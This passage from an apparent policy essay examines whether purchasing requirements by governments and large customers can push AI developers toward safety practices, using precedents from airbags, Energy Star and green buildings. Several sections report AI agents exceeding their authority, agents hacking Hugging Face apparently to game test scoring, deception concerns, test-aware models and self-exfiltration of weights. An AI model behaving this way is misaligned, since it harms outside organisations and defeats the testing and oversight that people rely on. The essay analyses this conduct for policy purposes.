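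The big increase came after a new federal rule. In July 1984, three months after Ford confirmed the GSA order, Dole required automatic protection in 10% of new cars from September 1986 and in all new cars from September 1989, unless enough states passed seat-belt laws first. Cars with airbags could earn extra credit toward the quota. By late 1988 the industry expected the number of cars with driver airbags to rise from 480,000 in one model year to 3.3 million in the next, the first year the rule covered every new car. The rule also allowed automatic belts, so it can't explain the whole increase. Customers preferred airbags, especially after news stories about drivers who had walked away from terrible crashes.

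Albaum, who had been on the board of an insurers' institute that campaigned for airbags, calls the 1984 rule the most influential decision in the history of airbag regulation. He credits the federal contracts only with helping a remnant of the industry survive until then. Even that is uncertain, because Mercedes-Benz, which sold about 85,000 cars a year in the United States, was also bringing airbags there. Its orders might have kept some suppliers in business without GSA's.

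The purchase produced useful evidence that airbags worked. NHTSA later counted 167 crashes in its test fleets in which airbags inflated, and knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate as designed. But GAO had warned that the project was too small to measure reliably how many deaths and injuries airbags prevented.

### Energy-saving equipment

The US Environmental Protection Agency created the Energy Star label in 1992 for office equipment that switches to a low-power mode when idle. Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues write in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power* that manufacturers paid little attention until April 1993, when President Clinton ordered agencies to buy only qualifying computers, monitors and printers. The order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), called the federal government the world's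 largest buyer of computer equipment. Harris and colleagues say participation then "skyrocketed" because manufacturers feared losing federal sales and falling behind with other customers. Their paper gives no figures for this, and two of them worked for the federal program that promotes such purchases.

President Bush tried the same approach in 2001 for standby power, the electricity a device uses when it is supposedly off. Agencies had to buy products that used no more than one watt on standby, or the lowest wattage available, when this was practical and saved money overall. Harris and colleagues assumed that the federal government bought about 5% of office equipment, 2% of large appliances and video equipment, and 0.5% of other consumer electronics. Alliance to Save Energy, an advocacy group, put the federal share of all energy-using products at about 10%. Despite the government's small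 share, Dell promised to redesign its mainstream desktop computers for customers everywhere to use less than one watt on standby.

Nobody measured how far the effect spread beyond companies like Dell. Harris and colleagues forecast that after five years the policy would save about 4,000 gigawatt-hours a year nationwide, compared with 230 in federal agencies. But they reached the national figure by assuming that the effect on the wider market would grow from 10% to 50%.

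Manufacturers also had other reasons to act. The change typically cost no more than $1 per device, and the better power supplies were smaller and worked in any country. European and Japanese authorities were also pressing for lower standby power, and bills in both houses of Congress would have required it. Dell's decision shows that a customer with perhaps 5% of the market can influence a product sold worldwide, although these other factors helped a lot.

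### Green buildings in California

The best measurement of such a spillover comes from *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014). Some California cities had required their own new buildings, but not those of private developers, to meet an environmental standard. This was usually LEED, a private rating system that awards points for features such as energy efficiency. Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of these cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of how much residents cared about the environment.

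From 2001 to 2008, private developers in cities with a rule registered about 2.1 more LEED buildings per year than those in the matched cities, an increase of roughly 30%. The rules led the cities themselves to register about 0.56 extra buildings per year, so the private increase was almost four times as large.

Cities that adopt green rules may differ from others in ways the matching missed. When Simcoe and Toffel compared each city with its own past, the estimated effect on private building was still positive but no longer statistically significant. A city with a rule might also favor green projects when granting permits. To check this, they looked at 80 neighboring cities without a rule and found about 12% more private registrations there than in similar cities elsewhere. This effect remained significant when they compared each neighboring city with its own past.

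They think the rules solved a coordination problem. Developers were reluctant to plan green buildings before local architects and builders knew how to make them, and architects were reluctant to pay for training before anyone wanted to hire them. The city's own projects gave architects a reason to start. The number of accredited professionals grew faster in cities with a rule and in their neighbors, though growth in the neighbors was already faster before the rules took effect, which weakens this evidence somewhat. If the rules had mainly raised awareness, the effect would have been larger in greener cities, and if they had mainly lowered suppliers' prices, it would have been larger in smaller cities. Neither was the case.

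Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where the government buys little, customers gain little or the technology is already mature. They cite an estimate that governments account for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. Governments probably account for a much smaller share of a frontier developer's sales.

### Why some changes spread

A buyer has the most influence on other people's products when its order covers a cost that the seller pays only once. After Ford had engineered an airbag for the Tempo, it could sell the same airbag to anyone. An architect who learned the LEED standard to design a library could also use it for an office building. Much AI safety work has a similar one-time cost. Testing a new model costs about the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people later use it, so if one customer's business pays for the test, every other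 customer gets a tested model.

The cost of each additional unit also matters. Low standby power added at most about $1 to the cost of a computer, so manufacturers could give it to everyone, whereas most car buyers wouldn't pay $830 for an airbag. Once a developer has trained a model to better resist prompt injection, including that improvement in every copy costs almost nothing. But if the developer has to pay staff to review suspicious conversations, its costs rise with the number of customers.

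Other customers also wanted what the government was asking for. Low-standby devices saved them money on electricity, and several studies found that tenants paid 3% to 5% more rent in LEED buildings. A bank would similarly welcome a model that a developer had made harder to trick to meet a government's requirements.

A customer can also make a change much cheaper by giving notice. The federal program delayed some of its standby limits by 6 to 12 months so that manufacturers could meet them in a regular redesign. AI developers release models often, so they have frequent chances to add a practice without interrupting their work. Adding it then would cost far less than meeting a new demand made a week before a launch.

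### What a requirement has to earn

The first section's condition for a safety practice to pay, $p \cdot R > C$, treated all revenue as profit and included delay in the cost. For a fast-growing developer, it helps to separate them:

$$R \cdot d \cdot m > C + W$$

$R$ is now the yearly revenue from customers who set the requirement, and $d$ is the chance that the developer would win their business with the required practice and lose it without. $m$ is the margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving the customer. $C$ is the yearly cost of compliance, and $W$ is the profit the developer loses by waiting.

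Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. That leaves 45% of revenue, close to the 44% gross margin that PitchBook (2026), an investment data company, had estimated before the filing. The example below uses 45% as a rough value for $m$. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 10% would be too low, because it also deducts research and other costs that the company would pay with or without a particular customer.

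The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue rose from more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter (Fortune, 2026) to $16.8 billion in the third, according to the newsletter thezvi. That is an increase of about $408 million in average weekly revenue. If a major new model brings in a quarter of such an increase, or $102 million a week, each week of delay costs $46 million in profit.

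Suppose also that compliance costs $5 million a year and delays one release a year by a week, and that the requirement has a 20% chance of deciding a sale. These figures are guesses, but we can use them to see which ones matter.

Anthropic's defense agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, about 1.2% of its revenue for the first half of 2026. Spread over two years, that is $100 million a year, or 0.15% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. The agreement would have mattered much more when Anthropic signed it in July 2025, because $200 million was 17% of the company's revenue for the previous six months. A buyer that waits a year to set conditions may lose most of its influence.

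Under these assumptions, meeting a requirement attached to that agreement would earn Anthropic $9 million a year ($100 million × 0.2 × 0.45). That would cover the $5 million cost of compliance if nothing delays the release, but not the $51 million total with a one-week delay. Even if the whole agreement depended on the requirement, the $45 million earned by meeting it would be less than that total.

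The requirement would have to cover about $566 million of revenue a year to pay for the one-week delay. That is a little under 1% of Anthropic's annual sales at the third-quarter rate. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Range tried | Yearly revenue the requirement must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it decides the sale | 20% | 1% to 100% | $11.3 billion down to $113 million |
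| Length of delay | 1 week | None to 4 weeks | $56 million to $2.1 billion |
| New model's extra revenue per week | $102 million | $20 million to $400 million | $156 million to $2.1 billion |
| Yearly cost of compliance | $5 million | $1 million to $20 million | $521 million to $732 million |
| Margin | 45% | 20% to 60% | $635 million down to $552 million |

The result depends most on the chance that the requirement decides the sale. If that chance is 1%, even customers who provide a tenth of Anthropic's revenue couldn't make a week's delay worthwhile. Buyers have considerable control over that chance. A pass-or-fail condition that officials enforce might raise it to nearly 100%, while a few points on a scoresheet might leave it near 1%.

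The profit margin matters little, because a lower margin reduces both what the developer loses when a customer leaves and what it loses by waiting.

The delay matters a great deal, but a buyer can reduce its cost to each developer by setting the same condition for all of them. Some of the revenue from a new model comes from customers who leave a competitor, and a developer loses less of that revenue by waiting a week if the competitor has to wait too.

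### Who is that large

A few private customers are already large enough to change what a developer does for everyone. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provided about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the nine months to September 2026. They averaged about $1.7 billion each, or $2.2 billion a year. On the same assumptions, a requirement from an average one of these customers would justify a delay of about four weeks. The filing doesn't name these customers. If they build their own products on Claude, they probably want the newest model as soon as possible and would be reluctant to ask for a delay.

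Most other large customers would have to act together. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* reports that about 250 customers brought in at least $10 million each over 12 months. Together they brought in at least $2.5 billion, more than four times the $566 million in the example. But a single customer spending $10 million a year would give Anthropic a reason to spend only $900,000. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that customers spending at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of first-half revenue. Business customers therefore have a great deal of combined buying power, but they rarely use it for a common purpose.

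### What weakens a buyer

A customer's threat to leave is less effective when the developer has more customers than it can serve. Anthropic has said that its main cloud partners were unwilling to provide all the capacity it needed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. If a customer worth $100 million a year leaves and the developer immediately resells 80% of the freed capacity at the same price, it loses only $20 million a year in business. In the earlier example, the requirement would then be worth $1.8 million, which is less than the cost of compliance.

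Buyers could gain bargaining power if demand fell. Muppidi and Hirsch point out that Anthropic must pay for some of its computing capacity whether it uses it or not. If servers stood idle, serving another customer would cost very little, so almost all of that customer's payments would be profit. Demand could fall quickly, because usage-based sales made up about 80% of first-half revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, and many customers aren't tied to long contracts. Buyers may have their best chance to demand safety work during a slump, although a developer short of money would also be under more pressure to release its next model.

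Buyers are also weaker when they have few alternatives. Ford was the only American carmaker offering airbags in 1986, so when GSA and Ford disagreed on price, GSA couldn't turn to another domestic supplier. If an agency demanded a safety practice that only one frontier developer had adopted, that developer could charge more for it. If none had adopted it, the agency would have to drop the demand or do without a frontier model.

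The US government has also accepted prices that leave it with almost no revenue to withhold. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would sell Claude to the government for $1 (Inc. Russia, 2025). The offer was part of GSA's OneGov program, which negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. If $R$ is $1, revenue from that sale cannot cover the cost of any safety practice. The low price might also weaken the False Claims Act, because if a court measured the government's loss by the price, triple damages would be $3 plus penalties.

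A company that sells its product for $1 presumably expects to gain something later, such as full-price renewals. If a developer hopes that agencies will eventually pay $80 million a year, officials can use that hope to set conditions. They should set them before the discount begins, while agencies can still easily refuse the product. By renewal, thousands of employees may depend on it, and the developer will know that.

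### What strengthens a buyer

Small customers can gain influence by asking for the same thing. A city or company that spends $12 million a year would give the developer in the example a reason to spend about $1.1 million on a safety practice, which is less than compliance would cost. Fifty such buyers would spend $600 million a year, enough to pay for the practice and a week's delay. GSA's shared contracts already combine federal agencies' demand, and state and local governments could add much more. Harris and colleagues cite an estimate that energy-efficient purchasing would save federal agencies more than $200 million a year, and that public savings could reach $1 billion if every other level of government did the same.

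Buyers need a common standard to combine their demands, but a bad one could do harm. Simcoe and Toffel note that a sharp cutoff can draw suppliers toward the minimum, including some that would otherwise have exceeded it. If fifty governments accepted the same five tests, a developer that had been running twelve might run only those five. Simcoe and Toffel also suggest that governments should sometimes avoid naming a private standard, because companies may have written it to prevent stricter regulation.

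Other buyers can also copy a requirement without agreeing to act together. New York State adopted criteria for energy-efficient purchasing similar to the federal ones. A state could likewise put GSA's AI clause into its own contracts. If it kept the wording, developers would have more revenue at stake and very little extra work.

Cloud companies may have more influence than any government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, and each could refuse to offer a model that hadn't passed an outside test. Suppose one of them accounts for 10% of Anthropic's revenue, or $6.7 billion a year, and half of its customers would switch to another model rather than buy from Anthropic directly. Requiring the test would then put about $3.4 billion a year at risk, roughly thirty times the revenue that would justify a week's delay if the sale were certain to depend on meeting the requirement.

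It is less clear whether cloud companies would want to do this. A platform without the newest model would lose customers to one that had it. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's biggest financial backers, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026), so it would bear part of the cost of holding back a release. And Anthropic says its cloud partners increasingly see it as a competitor, so they might impose a safety condition partly to slow down a rival.

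### One version or two

A developer can satisfy a large customer without changing anything for the others by building a separate version, and it will tend to do so when that costs less than applying the requirement to everyone. Ford would have had to spend about $370 million to fit airbags to all 350,000 cars at $1,050 each, just to win a GSA order for 5,000, so it sold the airbag as an option instead. If Dell sold about 5% of its desktops to the federal government, it had to change 20 computers for each one an agency bought, but changing all 20 cost no more than about $20 in total, and keeping two designs would probably have been more trouble.

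For AI developers, the important cost of a government requirement is often lost sales to other customers. Suppose a separate government version costs $30 million a year to build, test and support. Anthropic would lose about that much profit if applying the requirement to everyone made its other customers spend 0.1% less, so it should build a separate version even if the requirement would annoy them only slightly. A developer with $200 million in revenue would have to lose a third of its sales before a separate version was worth $30 million, so it would be more likely to change its product for everyone or give up the government's business.

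Improvements that other customers like or don't notice, such as better resistance to prompt injection and fewer invented facts, usually belong in the main version. Developers are more likely to create separate versions for restrictions on use, special data storage, or the removal of safeguards that one customer dislikes. Once a developer has built one government version, as Anthropic has, adding further differences also costs less.

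Testing is unusual because a developer can give the agency a later release date instead of a separate product. If an agency requires a test before its own staff use a new model, the developer can release the model to everyone else and deliver it to the agency a month later. The developer loses a month of the agency's extra spending, which is very little compared with $46 million a week. The public may still benefit from the results, but only after using the model for a month. To change the release for everyone, the agency would have to require the test before any customer gets the model, which could cost the developer far more than the agency's business is worth.

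## How far purchasing requirements reach catastrophic-risk practices

Most catastrophic-risk practices need conditions that apply to a developer's whole business rather than to one product, such as a test the developer must run before anyone gets access to a model. Buyers have rarely set such conditions.

| Practice | Does the customer gain from it? | Does any known buyer require it? | Could the buyer check it? |
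|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Little, unless the model could attack the customer's own systems | No, though defense officials may ask about evaluations | Partly, if a government laboratory or another expert repeats the tests |
| Securing model weights | Little for most customers, more for the military | Not clearly, though Congress has told the Department of Defense to write requirements | Yes, by sending in outside inspectors |
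| Checking for misaligned behavior | Yes, when an agent works on the customer's systems | Partly, because businesses test agents for unauthorized actions | Common failures yes, rare or hidden ones no |
| Overseeing models used inside the company | Almost nothing | No | Only through someone with access inside the company |
| Reporting incidents | Yes, if the incident affects the customer | GSA does where government data may be affected | Rarely, unless an employee or a victim speaks up |
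| Pausing training or release | Usually loses from it | No | A late release perhaps, paused training no |

### Weights, tests and incident reports

Weight security is the closest to a purchasing requirement. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the Department of Defense must put the security framework required by Section 1513 of the 2026 defense policy law into its purchasing rules and into CMMC, so that companies that develop, store or host AI for it must comply. But the department has suspended CMMC's outside assessments, citing cost, and unless it restores them for AI, developers may end up vouching for their own weight security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that the department must weigh the costs of the security requirements against the benefits.

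A bill introduced by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand on September 29 would also require large suppliers to report on their security (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). It would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in defense AI contracts, if they spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to describe in every bid how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights from theft, and recertify this information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report anything that posed an acute national security risk within 72 hours.

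As reported, the bill requires developers to describe their security but sets no minimum standard, so a developer could truthfully report weak protection and still win the contract. Officials could still use the reports to compare bidders, and a signed statement about who can copy the weights is specific enough to create liability under the False Claims Act if it is knowingly false. A June proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is much weaker. It would have the department issue nonbinding guidance on insider threats.

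Banks has some grounds for his worry about insiders. In an October letter to Hegseth, he cited the conviction in January of a former Google engineer who stole confidential AI information to benefit businesses in China, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. Outside suppliers are a weak point too. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), a critical blog post, describes an unauthorized group that reached a restricted model on the day it was announced, through a contractor's access to an outside vendor's system. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, but a security requirement limited to the developer's own systems would not have covered this breach.

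Purchasing rules require less information about dangerous-capability tests. In October 2026 the Department of Defense issued standard contract language to carry out the President's order on truthful and neutral AI. Officials may also ask for information about a model's training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on its intended use and risk, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. For a routine purchase, such as a chatbot to process travel claims, an official is unlikely to ask about nerve agents. The 2026 defense law also tells intelligence agencies to develop testing standards for widely available models, with safety among the criteria. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, calls this framework "threadbare" compared with the previous administration's guidance, which specified particular risks and ways to reduce them.

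Gillibrand proposes the most ambitious definition of an incident. GSA's clause covers security incidents that may affect government data. Her earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), includes a model's attempt to copy out its own weights. It also includes deceptive behavior, capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons, and automated research toward more powerful AI, if the supplier had not already disclosed them to the department. Under such a definition, a developer could have an incident to report even if no customer was harmed. The Vanguard USA reports that the notification system in the September bill grew out of this earlier bill.

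But only the developer would see most of these events. If it chose not to report one, the department would probably find out only from an employee.

### When an agent oversteps, its customer suffers too

Customers have a strong interest in preventing one kind of misaligned behavior, in which AI agents exceed their authority. If a company tells an agent to tidy up old files and the agent deletes the payroll records, the company pays for the mistake. Researchers who worry about loss of control want to prevent this behavior for a different reason, but they want much the same training and tests.

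OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported, and Reuters relayed, that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, and the tests reportedly also raised concerns about deception.

Shelving the model was probably expensive. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, Mowshowitz wrote that the company clearly had the best model on offer and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI released its next version of Astra. But releasing the model could also have been expensive, because business customers would not keep paying for an agent that ignored its instructions. A company that cared only about sales might well have shelved it too.

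OpenAI had other reasons for caution too. It had recently admitted that its agents broke into another company's systems, and a US senator had opened an investigation. Knowing what OpenAI did with the model internally would help clarify its motive. A company worried only about customers would withhold the product but let its own engineers keep using it, while one worried about loss of control would restrict its engineers too. There is some evidence that OpenAI was worried about loss of control. Days before the report about GPT-6.1, it said it was pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Associated Press and others reported. That pause went beyond anything customers could have demanded of a product they didn't yet have. It is unclear whether the pause applied to GPT-6.1.

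The case supports the modest claim that when a dangerous behavior would also annoy customers, a developer can justify taking it seriously on commercial grounds, and sales staff will partly support safety staff who argue for a delay.

The overlap is limited even here, because customers will tolerate more failures than outsiders should. Suppose a company gains $2 million a year by giving an agent 100,000 tasks worth $20 each. The agent exceeds its authority once in 10,000 tasks, and each of those ten incidents costs the company $5,000 to fix. The company still comes out $1.95 million ahead, so it renews the contract, and it would pay at most $50,000 a year to prevent the incidents. But if one incident in a hundred spreads to other organizations and causes $30 million of damage, the expected harm to them is $3 million a year, which is more than the company gains from the agent.

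Similarly, an agent that deceives customers by hiding its mistakes is a bad product. But a model that behaves well in a safety test only because it recognizes the test might serve every customer perfectly for years, giving them no reason to complain until it did something terrible.

Stolen weights harm the seller more than the customer. A thief can run the model without paying, so the developer has a commercial reason to guard it, but that reason weakens as the model ages. Models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A two-year-old model may therefore be worth little to its developer, though a criminal could still strip out its safeguards and use it. The added danger from such a theft also shrinks as freely downloadable models catch up. The same article cites an estimate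 by the research institute Epoch AI that these trail the best closed models by only about four months. For general abilities, the developer's incentive and the added danger may therefore decline together. But if a model is unusually good at something dangerous that the free models still can't do, its theft could remain a serious risk after the developer has lost much of its commercial reason to prevent it.

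### Risks that customers don't notice

Purchasing requirements overlap much less with safeguards against biological misuse, because blocking questions about dangerous viruses does nothing for most customers. Buyers also can't rely on testing a product before accepting it. According to The New Republic, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may not discover some of a model's capabilities until after deployment.

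Customers see even less of internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models for its own work. A developer might use a model for months to write code and run experiments before selling it, or never sell it. Purchasing conditions, including GSA's, usually apply to a delivered product.

This gap could become very important. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to CBS News, the prospectus also warns that models could pass on flaws to their successors that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Customers would see the improved product but have no particular reason to ask how closely people had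 supervised the models that built it, and their payments would fund the next round of development.

Refusing to buy a model because it is too risky wouldn't remove the danger either, since the developer could still use it internally. A buyer who wants to influence internal use has to set a condition on the company as a whole, such as accepting bids only from developers that let outsiders review how they use their own models.

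### Sales after the Hugging Face attack

Customers might care about such risks after a visible failure. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, many of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluation group, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would score them. The victim was an outside company, and the failure happened in OpenAI's own testing rather than in a product someone had bought. Customers therefore had a good opportunity to punish a developer for endangering other people.

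There doesn't seem to have been a large-scale boycott of OpenAI. The Business Times reported on August 13 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion. On September 29, Axios cited unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. If both figures are roughly right, revenue grew by about 75% in less than seven weeks, which would be hard to reconcile with a general boycott.

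We can't conclude from the figures that customers were indifferent. Both figures date from after the attack, so there is no earlier baseline. The two reports may also have used different measures, since recurring revenue leaves out some sales that an annualized total includes. OpenAI also began releasing a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, which could have raised revenue despite the attack. If revenue would have reached $77 billion without the attack, customers' reaction cost OpenAI $7 billion even though revenue rose sharply. Many large customers were probably also in the middle of contracts and couldn't leave quickly.

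Some customers may have wanted to leave but found nowhere better to go. Anthropic also disclosed incidents in which its agents hacked other companies, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Its quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, according to Yeni Şafak. Mowshowitz doesn't include the hacking incidents among his reasons for the slowdown, though it could look like a punishment for them.

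Monthly spending by individual customers would be much better evidence. Researchers could compare companies that let OpenAI's agents into their own systems with companies that used only its chatbot, from June until the new model appeared. If the first group cut its spending more, the attack probably made customers worry about their own security. To detect concern for outsiders, researchers would need something like purchasing records in which a customer with no agents of its own gave the attack as a reason for leaving.

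In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. Nothing in the sales figures suggests that lost customers forced the decision. Fear of another attack, pressure from officials and embarrassment are all more likely causes.

### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It then replaced this promise with more flexible commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME part of the reasoning, saying it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

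Anthropic has kept to this position since. In June, according to Tech Trenches, it said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Dario Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators inside the developers, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. On Mowshowitz's reading, the October prospectus takes the same position, that Anthropic will host evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. According to Yeni Şafak, the company also warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals.

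This policy has a safety argument as well as a commercial one. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies may produce equally dangerous models a few months later. This argument may be right even though it suits a company that wants to keep selling. It is weakest when a pause would fix a specific danger in the developer's own model, because then the pause helps regardless of what rivals do. OpenAI's pauses were of this kind, and it made them alone, which casts some doubt on the claim that competition makes unilateral pauses impossible. However, pausing for a few weeks after an accident costs far less than waiting indefinitely for safety research.

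Under the assumptions in the previous section, each week's delay to a major release costs a developer of Anthropic's size about $46 million in profit, so a 13-week pause would cost about $600 million. The actual cost could be higher because customers move to newer models quickly. If a purchasing requirement had a one-in-five chance of deciding each sale, it would have to cover about $6.7 billion of yearly revenue to pay for the pause. No buyer has offered a developer close to that much business in return for restraint.

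Rivals can take Anthropic's revenue only because customers will switch to a better model, so the competitive pressure not to pause comes largely from buyers. They add to it unintentionally whenever they choose the newest product. Customers would relieve some of this pressure if they agreed to wait for a tested model, but each has a reason to let the others wait instead.

### Turning promises into conditions of purchase

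Frontier developers have promised to publish safety frameworks, give outside evaluators access and follow a White House accord. A government could refuse to buy from a company that broke these promises. Such conditions should be less burdensome than new ones because developers have already agreed to them in principle. They would also replace a purely reputational penalty with a financial one.

A published safety framework is the easiest of these to check because an official can look it up. But requiring a framework would change little at companies that already have one, and a developer could comply with a one-page statement of good intentions. The developer could also rewrite the framework after winning the contract, as Anthropic's change in February shows. A stronger requirement would have the developer name the tests it ran on the version it is delivering, attach the results, and warn the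 buyer before weakening any commitment.

The best objection is that companies will promise less if their promises become enforceable. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to twelve tests and a competitor's commits it to three. If either can lose a contract for skipping a promised test, the first developer has four times as many ways to lose it, and its lawyers will want to cut the list. The government could avoid this by setting its own minimum, say six tests, and enforcing only those. But it would then have to decide which tests matter and update the list as models change, which requires expertise that most purchasing offices lack.

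Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff, could examine things that can't be checked with a questionnaire. They could see unreleased models, read records of what agents did during training, and notice if the company had dropped a promised test from its schedule without saying so. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to host such evaluators.

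Evaluators may find that a model is unsafe but be unable to stop the developer from deploying it. A purchasing contract could help by letting the buyer suspend orders after a bad report. For this to work, evaluators would need the right to report directly to the buyer, and someone other than the developer should choose and pay them. The buyer should also be told whenever the developer denies evaluators access, since a developer that fears a bad report may restrict what they can see.

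The cost would be manageable. If a team cost a developer $10 million a year and delayed nothing, then at the previous section's 45% margin, about $22 million of yearly sales that depended on having the team would cover it. Security is the harder problem, because each evaluator with broad access is one more insider who could leak secrets or steal weights, which is what worries Banks. Governments could vet evaluators as they vet their own staff, but there may not be enough qualified people. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

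### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Under the accord, an internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent board committee oversees this work. Because monitoring begins during training, the accord covers internal models as well as products.

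The signatories' recent promise to work with an outside auditor is not legally enforceable, so a purchasing condition could make a real difference. For example, a clause could let GSA suspend orders from any developer whose outside auditor has not reported within the past year. The signatories could hardly call this clause unreasonable after making that promise.

The accord would need much more detail to serve this purpose. It creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A developer could hire a friendly firm, give it only a summary to read and truthfully claim an independent assessment. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure says auditors need the underlying data and records, including how models changed and what they did after deployment.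 A purchasing clause could list those records, and the government could reject an audit that didn't cover them.

Requiring every vendor to be a signatory would be a mistake. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, Hindustan Times reports. Agencies buy many models through those two companies' clouds, so the rule could cut them off from models whose developers had signed. It would be better to require the controls from whoever trains the model and let cloud companies forward the developer's evidence.

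A more fundamental objection is that this amounts to regulation that Congress hasn't voted on. The administration's June order on testing frontier models expressly authorizes no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a condition that every developer had to meet to sell to the government might look like a mandatory license. Unlike with a license, a developer could refuse the condition and keep its private customers. That difference shrinks if the government also presses contractors to drop the developer, as the Department of Defense did with Anthropic. That dispute is also a reason to fear that an official could use a vague safety condition against a company for reasons unrelated to safety. Congress could reduce both dangers by writing the condition into law, with published standards and a right of appeal.

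A government also might not enforce the condition. If every frontier developer failed, the agency would have to give up its AI tools or grant a waiver, and officials under orders to adopt AI quickly would probably grant the waiver. A milder penalty would be more believable, such as holding back 10% of each payment until the auditor's report arrived.

### Since October

No federal buyer appears to have made a published framework, embedded evaluators or the accord a condition of purchase by mid-November 2026. GSA's final clause contains no such condition. The Department of Defense's October guidance treats its truthfulness and neutrality provisions as material terms and gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written complaint about a model's output. This shows that the department can apply a condition on model behavior across its purchases when the President orders one, but the guidance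 leaves questions about safeguards to each purchasing official.

Federal purchasing requirements could still be extended to catastrophic-risk practices. On October 4 the President announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report, due around the start of February 2027, could recommend purchasing conditions, though the President has described his approach as corporate "self-policing". The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a draft of part of next year's defense law, includes an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program at the Department of Defense.

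Gottheimer would rather regulate developers directly. The bill he introduced with Representative Mike Lawler on November 10 would require them to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. These rules would apply to every covered developer, whether or not it sold anything to the government. But a developer could deploy its model if the government missed the deadline, so the agency would need enough skilled staff to finish each review in time.
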